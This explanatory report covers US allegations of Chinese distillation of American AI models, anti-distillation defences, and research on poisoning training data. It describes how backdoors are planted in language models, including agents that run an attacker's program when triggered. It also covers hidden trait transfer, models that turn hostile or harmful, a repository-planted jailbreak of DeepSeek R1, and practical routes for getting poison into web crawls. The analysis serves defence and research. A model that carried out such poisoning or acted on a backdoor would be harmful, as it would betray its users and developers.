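On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Kratsios named no companies and attributed the campaigns to foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", which implies state support. The State Department also told its diplomats to warn foreign governments and others about distilled models, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*.

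In July the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which it presented as one of the best models in the world. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios praising "legitimate AI distillation" in the same statement and condemning only the covert, large-scale kind.

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, advisory AA26-251A of 8 September 2026, by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and that this copying was the core of the companies' development strategy.

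The agencies' wording on Beijing's role is much weaker. Their summary reads "Likely with Chinese government awareness", and their section on attribution reads "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Both phrases are hedged and concern only what the government knew, not whether it ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction and presented the government's awareness as an inference.

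Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the twelve existed. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone train on its output. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models each company copied.

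China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a "neutral technical approach" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. In July, however, Moonshot had denied the charge about Kimi K3 and credited its own innovations.

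At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

The Commerce Ministry has also accused American companies of distillation, saying in July that many of them "have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This may well be true without being comparable to what Chinese companies are accused of. Several leading Chinese models are free to download, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, so an American developer doesn't need false accounts.

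The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss when it concerns books and journalism. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company that trained its model on other people's novels is badly placed to call it theft when a rival trains on that model's answers. But the comparison does not excuse the false accounts, and it has no bearing on whether a state was involved.

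### How much did the copying help?

American officials disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. One who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Kratsios made a more modest claim in a memo quoted by Asia Times, writing that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

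The White House made the most ambitious claim, about Kimi K3, within days of the model's release, and it drew immediate doubt. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some emphasised the model's technical innovations.

One kind of evidence is a model's answers about its own identity. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts designed to get past Chinese models' built-in identities. Qwen-Max then answered that it was "Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic", and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, Cheung treats these answers as signs of copying. They are suggestive at best, because the web is full of pasted chatbot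 conversations and a model can pick up a rival's name from an ordinary crawl.

Watermarks would be better evidence. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into its model's choice of words, too faint for a reader to notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a model, even when only 5 per cent of the training text is watermarked. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. If outsiders could examine the government's analysis, it might settle part of the argument.

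The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, saying it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Even if V3 learned from a billion tokens of Claude's answers, they would have added only about $15,000 at list price. The main saving is in the expert labour and failed experiments that went into making the teacher model good. A copier gets the benefit of those for almost nothing, but it still has to pretrain a capable student model on trillions of tokens and find the chips to do it.

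Lawfare quotes DeepSeek's estimate that its V4 model trails the best models by about three to six months. One would expect a lag of that size from a company that copies each new American model as it appears, but also from a good company with fewer chips, so the lag is weak evidence of how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying.

### Where the Chinese state comes in

A company's copying becomes state intelligence activity if a government directs it, and no public evidence shows that Beijing directed any of the six companies. Official Chinese documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper and easier for manufacturers to use, but Reuters found that they do not instruct companies to distil American models. A press release about the advisory, carried in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, stresses that better Chinese models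 strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks. Even if that is true, it does not show that the government ordered the copying.

Military research shows a stronger link to the state. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, partly compiled by Jamestown. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army's Unit 96941 wanted a program to summarise military source code, but judged outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries that would run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that could monitor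 social media.

Many of the other papers are weaker evidence. Some military institutes used distillation to shrink image-recognition models to fit on drones, which need not involve an American model. Several of Cheung's footnotes also do not support the claims attached to them. For example, Cheung describes one university paper as an attempt to avoid detection while distilling, but the title in the footnote is about planting backdoors in models that several parties train together. Reuters calls Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, while Cheung infers from its number that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

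Unit 96941's project is still a documented case of a state body turning a foreign model's answers into training data, but it looks more like opportunistic research than espionage. GPT-3.5 was an old commercial product by the time the paper appeared in 2025, its summaries contained no secrets, and the researchers published what they had done. The companies' alleged campaigns involved plenty of concealment, but no one has demonstrated a link to state orders. No public case combines concealment with a demonstrated state role. Cheung argues that the published papers are probably "just the tip of the iceberg", since Chinese institutions have good reasons to keep such work quiet. That is plausible, but it is conjecture.

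### Answers that spoil a copy

Developers can try to keep copiers out or make the answers less useful to them. Anthropic has built programs that look for coordinated accounts and requests designed to extract reasoning. It has also tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that copiers most often abused, and it shares technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Such measures have not stopped the copying, which is partly why Just Security argues for sanctions.

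In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised companies to use a more unusual defence and "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning, a different but still correct route to the answer, and changes of style as options. The company would not tell suspects, who could then switch accounts, but it would inform genuine safety researchers.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues tested a more precise version in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). At many points in its reasoning, a model could choose any of several tokens and still reach the right answer. Their method uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which of these tokens would most harm the training of a student model, and makes the teacher model more likely to choose them. In their experiments on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did markedly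 worse than students trained on ordinary output from a teacher of similar accuracy. The defence therefore works under test conditions, though it makes the teacher somewhat less accurate. But a real copier's model may be very different from the stand-in, and the copier may mix in answers from several teachers. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already run quality checks to catch countermeasures of this kind.

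At least one developer appears to have built a decoy for rivals that train on its model's output. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Programmers who examined the code reported a setting that inserts descriptions of fake software tools into the assistant's traffic, so that anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would also collect the fakes. The code indicates that Anthropic prepared this measure, but not how widely the company used it or whether it damaged anyone's model.

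Secretly altered answers can also harm customers who are not copying the model. A company that sends thousands of similar requests may be copying a model, or it may be testing one or processing insurance claims. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected get worse answers and have no way to know it.

Feeding altered answers to a copier is a mild form of data poisoning, so American security agencies have, in effect, publicly advised companies to degrade Chinese developers' training data. The copier collects the answers in violation of the model owner's terms, and the stated aim is only to make them less useful. But a developer that has identified a copier's accounts controls part of what the copier's model will learn, and could in principle use that control to teach it something more harmful than poor reasoning.

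## What does poisoned training data do to a model?

Poisoned data can make a model worse overall, change its beliefs or preferences, or plant a backdoor. It can also teach a model something that none of the poisoned examples states. Researchers have produced all four effects in experiments, but with very different amounts of poisoned data. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, whereas making a model worse overall takes a noticeable share of its training data.

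### Why a few documents can be enough

Each page in a model's training data slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Suppose someone publishes 250 pages claiming that the capital of France is Lyon. The training data also contains many thousands of pages that give the capital as Paris, and their adjustments outweigh those from the false pages. Now suppose that the 250 pages instead contain a phrase found nowhere else, always followed by nonsense. No clean page shows what should follow that phrase, so nothing counteracts the false pages' adjustments, and the model learns to predict nonsense after it.

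Nearly all the training text lacks the trigger phrase, so the model still learns to make normal predictions and its ordinary behaviour stays the same. It can fit both the normal and the poisoned text by writing nonsense only when the phrase appears. Tests that leave out the phrase will then not reveal the problem.

Larger models need fewer examples to learn, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. This may make up for any dilution of the poison by the additional clean text they are trained on.

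Clean text also helps confine the bad behaviour to the trigger. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all of which included a trigger. The model's misbehaviour was only weakly linked to the trigger, because training without any trigger-free conversations gave it little basis for learning that the trigger mattered. A real pretraining set contains plenty of text without the trigger.

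### Making a model worse, or making it wrong

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage. They trained small models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. On clean test material, the damage roughly followed a power law:

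Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the best settings for a model shifted smoothly as poison was added, a would equal 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues reproduce such exponents in a simplified mathematical model where rare examples carry much of the useful information. In that model, the exponent is always below 2, so small doses do more harm than they would if the best settings shifted smoothly.

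Even so, the experiments used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies do. One per cent of the pretraining data for the K2 team's largest model would be 151 billion tokens, or about 90 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. An outsider would struggle to supply that much, and the developer would probably notice the effect on the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect with ordinary performance tests.

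Planting a false belief should take less poisoned text, because that text only has to compete with other text on the same subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false ending to the same sentence. Its experiments vary the false share of the added training text from 10 to 100 per cent, but that text covers only a narrow set of facts.

Asking a model about a fact may not reveal whether the poisoning worked. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents that contained no trigger and compared them with models trained on matching true documents. The models then played a card game in which their choices depended on knowing capital cities. Even when a poisoned model correctly answered a direct question about a capital, its choices in the game leaned towards the false answer.

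Tian and Rizoiu also used Facebook posts with a misleading claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models lost the inflated number of arrests but still asserted that people had been arrested for arson. In another test, misleading wording produced that assertion even when the number in the training text stayed at 24, so a fact-checker who looked only at the number would have missed the problem. The general impression may matter more than any figure to a state that wants to influence decisions.

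Poisoning is less effective at controlling longer answers. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks meant to make a model include a chosen item, such as a name or a year, in its answers on a particular task. The average success rate fell from 33.7 per cent for 100-word answers to 11.4 per cent for 1,000-word ones. This suggests that an attacker would find it harder to control the contents of a long intelligence briefing than a short reply.

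### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1 per cent in 2024. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the percentage matters.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for each size, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. Training three models for each of the 24 combinations gave 72 models.

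The backdoor was meant to make a model write harmless gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which the researchers could measure without post-training. They gave each model 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. Models of all four sizes finished training with increases above 200 when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

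The backdoor took hold quite suddenly. Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs show almost no effect for roughly the first half of training. The models then begin to produce gibberish after training on about 110 to 190 of the poisoned documents, with the number varying by model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. At the usual ratio of training tokens to model size, that is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked on both models, although the poisoned share was about 22 times larger for the smallest. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1 per cent of the data.

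| Training set | Total tokens | Documents needed for 0.1 per cent | Share represented by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the experiment | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
| Largest model in the experiment | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |
| K2 team's largest model | 15.1 trillion | About 9 million | 0.000003 per cent |

Under the percentage rule, the number of documents an attacker must poison grows with the training set, from thousands to millions. Under the fixed-count rule, that number stays the same, but a larger training set gives the defender more text to search. The last row is only a calculation; Souly and colleagues did not test a training set anywhere near that size.

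A repeat of the experiment used a different backdoor, which made a public model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. Phrases that resembled the trigger did not set off the backdoor.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

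A fixed count does not hold for every kind of training, though. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that poisoning less than about 5 per cent of human preference ratings did not create a general backdoor, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

Further clean training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language switch gradually became less reliable. The speed of this decline varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three such comparisons and declined to draw conclusions about the cause.

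They were also cautious about what the main result means for commercial models. They had not tested whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, or whether complex behaviour would need more poisoned data. Anthropic added that the pattern might not hold for larger models, and that previous work had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size, which goes beyond what the experiment showed.

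### Backdoors that make an agent act

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from a server the attacker would control. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

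Hu and colleagues compared a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request with one that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The table gives success rates for the more effective of two kinds of poison, measured after all post-training and averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Natural trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Natural trigger: single attempt | Inserted trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Inserted trigger: single attempt |
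|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline success rate of about 92 per cent is the share of requests for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. That is a fair measure for an attacker who expects the trigger to come up often and needs only one success. On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command about half the time. Results also depended heavily on chance. With the natural trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models had success rates ranging from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent over 32 attempts.

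The backdoor was well hidden. After post-training, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts without the trigger, and clean models never issued it. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one. The natural trigger worked just as well in forms absent from the poisoned data, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than memorised examples.

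In this experiment, a share of 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250-document experiment. It was spread across roughly half a million documents of around 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried far smaller doses. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in every model they tested. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4 per cent of requests. Its success rate on single attempts was 0.07 per cent. That dose contained slightly more tokens than the one that reliably produced gibberish, although the gibberish models had not gone through post-training.

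Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Their main results support this for models between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, but the results from runs with less poison are less consistent. With 50,000 documents and the inserted trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command for 20.8 per cent of requests, and the 4-billion-parameter model for only 0.8 per cent. These were single runs, and the larger model was also trained on more clean text, so chance or dilution could explain the difference. The trend is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

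### Why later training may not remove a backdoor

In the agent study, post-training on clean data did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model over 32 attempts was only 30.2 per cent right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Post-training taught it that format, which made the agent more useful and the backdoor more effective. The success rate was 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after training on ranked answers and 92.7 per cent after graded practice tasks.

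Post-training on clean data sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in models with up to 8 billion parameters by poisoning the example answers used to train them. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2 per cent) was enough for the backdoor to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Further training on clean ranked answers then disabled it.

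The subject of the clean data may explain the difference. Both studies took their ranked answers from the same public collection, which is used to train models to respond harmlessly to dangerous requests. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* changed how models respond to such requests, so the clean answers directly covered the affected behaviour. Hu and colleagues' backdoor concerned computer commands, which those answers hardly cover. If this explanation is right, a developer can remove some backdoors without knowing the trigger, but only if its clean data happens to cover the affected behaviour. The studies also differed in when the poison entered training, which could matter.

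Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors designed to produce gibberish survived two kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had planted the backdoors after pretraining.

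The agent study's post-training used about 150,000 example answers, 9,369 pairs of ranked answers and 200 practice tasks, far less than a commercial developer would use. The study also skipped mid-training, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well poison would survive that stage.

### Learning what the data never states

Poisoned data can cause behaviour that does not appear in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers gave the flawed code an innocent purpose, such as a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The model had apparently learned what kind of assistant to be from the purpose of the code as well as its flaws.

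In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to prefer owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number list, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. They call this transfer of a preference subliminal learning.

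Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained one model on insecure code, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student model trained on those lists gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of comparison models. Step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems also passed on the trait, even after filters had removed wrong answers and any sign of misbehaviour.

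Numbers can carry a trait in this way because the teacher and student start with the same parameters. Changing those parameters to make a model like owls also slightly changes how it picks numbers, and training a student to copy those choices changes its parameters in a similar way. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically for small training steps. Traits did not transfer between unrelated models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass them to each other, probably because they started with the same parameters.

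If a Chinese developer distills Claude by training its own model on Claude's answers, that model is unlikely to pick up hidden traits this way, because the two models did not start from the same parameters. The risk is higher for a developer that trains a public model on text from another version of the same model. Cloud and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also hide traits in web text, but they did not demonstrate this. Nature Asia reported that they acknowledge that preferences for animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

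The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's parameters, and largely disappeared when the background instructions in the test differed from those in training. Clarke and colleagues saw some transfer when they retrained a whole model, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

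Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data can make poison stronger. They used 5,000 number lists, none containing any German, from a model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for these lists had included a particular cue. A student model trained on the lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, requested without the cue, and trained another student on the mixture. It answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the cue appeared and never when it did not.

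They explain this as a problem of telling two possible causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the cue and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so the student could connect German with either. It mostly connects German with the task, and since ordinary conversation does not involve number lists, nothing shows. The clean lists include the task without the German influence, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that the student shows in conversation is:

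L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the cue. With these set at 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises the figure to 76 per cent, while adding any number of unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3 per cent. The formula's agreement with the experiment is only rough support for it, because the constants were chosen for illustration.

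The same pattern appeared without a hidden signal. Models trained on 600 examples of obsolete bird names from an 1838 book answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, in at most 10 per cent of answers. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised the rate to more than 70 per cent when the cue was present. In another test, training on examples of a model cheating on small tasks led to harmful answers on other subjects. The rate of harmful answers rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent once Clarke and colleagues mixed in honest examples.

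A developer could therefore test a suspicious batch of data by itself, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoor in the model after mixing that batch with good data. Clarke and colleagues showed this mainly in two language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, nearly always using LoRA. They did not test pretraining.

### What nobody has shown in public

No public experiment shows an outsider subverting a frontier model in a way that is both lasting and selective. Hu and colleagues come closest to showing a lasting effect, but their largest model had 4 billion parameters. They also put the poison into the training set themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could do so. Anthropic considers getting poisoned data into the training set a bigger obstacle than the number of poisoned documents needed.

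Their backdoor also produced a fixed command. The sabotage that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028 would require a coding model to recognise American software and insert a different subtle flaw each time. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether poisoned pretraining data can implant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings as durably.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of up to 32 billion parameters that were trained for a more political purpose. Under narrow conditions, they encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician, and otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The researchers planted the loyalty by fine-tuning the models directly, using data that was 3 to 12.5 per cent poison in their tests. An insider might be able to do this, but somebody who can only publish web pages could not.

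Banerjee and Aarne's example of poisoning outside the laboratory is text planted in a repository, which reportedly let users get past the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a leading commercial model. However, the researcher who planted the text, known as Pliny the Liberator, co-wrote the account they cite. Only DeepSeek could train a version of R1 without the text to check whether it made the difference. Even if the account is right, helping users evade a model's rules falls far short of making the model secretly serve a foreign state.

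Cost is one reason for the gap in the evidence. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model took four and a half days on 16 advanced chips, and they had to repeat it for every variation. A frontier model needs thousands of chips for weeks or months. Only a few companies could run the same test at that scale, and none has published one.

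## Can an outsider get poisoned material into a major training set?

An outsider can get poisoned material into a major training set, but only in small amounts and without knowing which pages will get through. Researchers have found a page of machine-generated nonsense in a public training dataset that came from a website built to trap web crawlers. Commercial developers keep their filters secret, so it is unclear how often such pages reach their models. People who supply data, or who can alter a dataset or model that others download, face fewer obstacles.

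### Expired links and predictable copies

Early studies of poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could change it in practice.

Many image datasets contained only web addresses and captions, because republishing the images was expensive and raised privacy and copyright problems. Users downloaded the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some domain names had lapsed, and anyone who bought one could put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images. They bought some lapsed domains, served no images and counted the requests. In six months they logged more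 than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes periodic copies, whose timing was predictable. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a copy preserves whatever an article contained at that moment, so an attacker could have timed an edit to be copied before anyone undid it. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

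The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the lapsed-domain method. One domain in an older dataset looked suspicious, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Six of the ten datasets in the study then added digital fingerprints of their images, and the most popular download program gained an option to discard images that do not match. This option also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets published after the study first appeared had no fingerprints. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its copies of the site, but Carlini and colleagues reported no fix.

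### From web page to training text

Language models learn mostly from the stored text of web crawls, so a page must already contain the poisoned text when the crawler copies it. A program then extracts the page's main text and may discard the poisoned passage along with menus and other clutter. Filters and deduplication remove many of the remaining pages, and some developers have a model rewrite what is left.

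For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 editions of Common Crawl and kept 9.7 billion, or one in 26. Many of the discarded documents were repeat captures of the same page, so any one page had a better chance than that of being kept. The researchers removed exact copies, then near-copies that differed only in details such as headers, and finally repeated passages within documents. An attacker who posts the same text at thousands of addresses therefore gains little from most of the copies.

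The best evidence that hostile pages get into training data comes from websites run by some opponents of AI, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages or feed them faulty text and code. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's editions for the first half of 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from earlier Common Crawl editions. The two earlier editions they checked had captured 36 pages from one trap, and one of those pages had reached FineWeb. It contains nonsense such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter was 98.5 per cent confident that the page was English.

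Zhang and colleagues then used four public filtering pipelines to process material from a service that generates deliberately faulty text and code. For comparison, they also ran unfiltered web pages and code from public repositories through them.

| Pipeline | Faulty material kept | Ordinary material kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
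| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The comparison for text exaggerates how well the faulty material did against ordinary pages, because only 28 per cent of those pages were in English. Even so, none of the pipelines removed text because it was wrong. They test whether prose looks like good prose and whether code has a valid structure. When three researchers checked a sample of the code by hand, they found faults in two-thirds of it. The StarCoder2 figure applies only to code already in a public repository, since that pipeline does not use web pages.

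Some developers try to check facts. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses language models to score each web page for factual accuracy and other qualities, and keeps only pages with high overall scores. It is hard to tell how much this helps. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the faults in their sample, and the models' answers agreed only weakly or moderately with the human checkers' answers.

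Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the faulty material, so its effect is unknown. Its mistakes are also scattered, whereas a poisoner would want them to push a model in the same direction. Pages from the Pravda network, which do promote a consistent message, have also turned up in Common Crawl.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker could also write on websites that belong to others. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a random web page would reach a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

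P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the pairs.

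The remaining pages went through filters from Olmo 3's public pipeline. Simple rules on length, repetition and the like passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of the rest. That makes about 5.5 per cent for the filters together, and the full estimate is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

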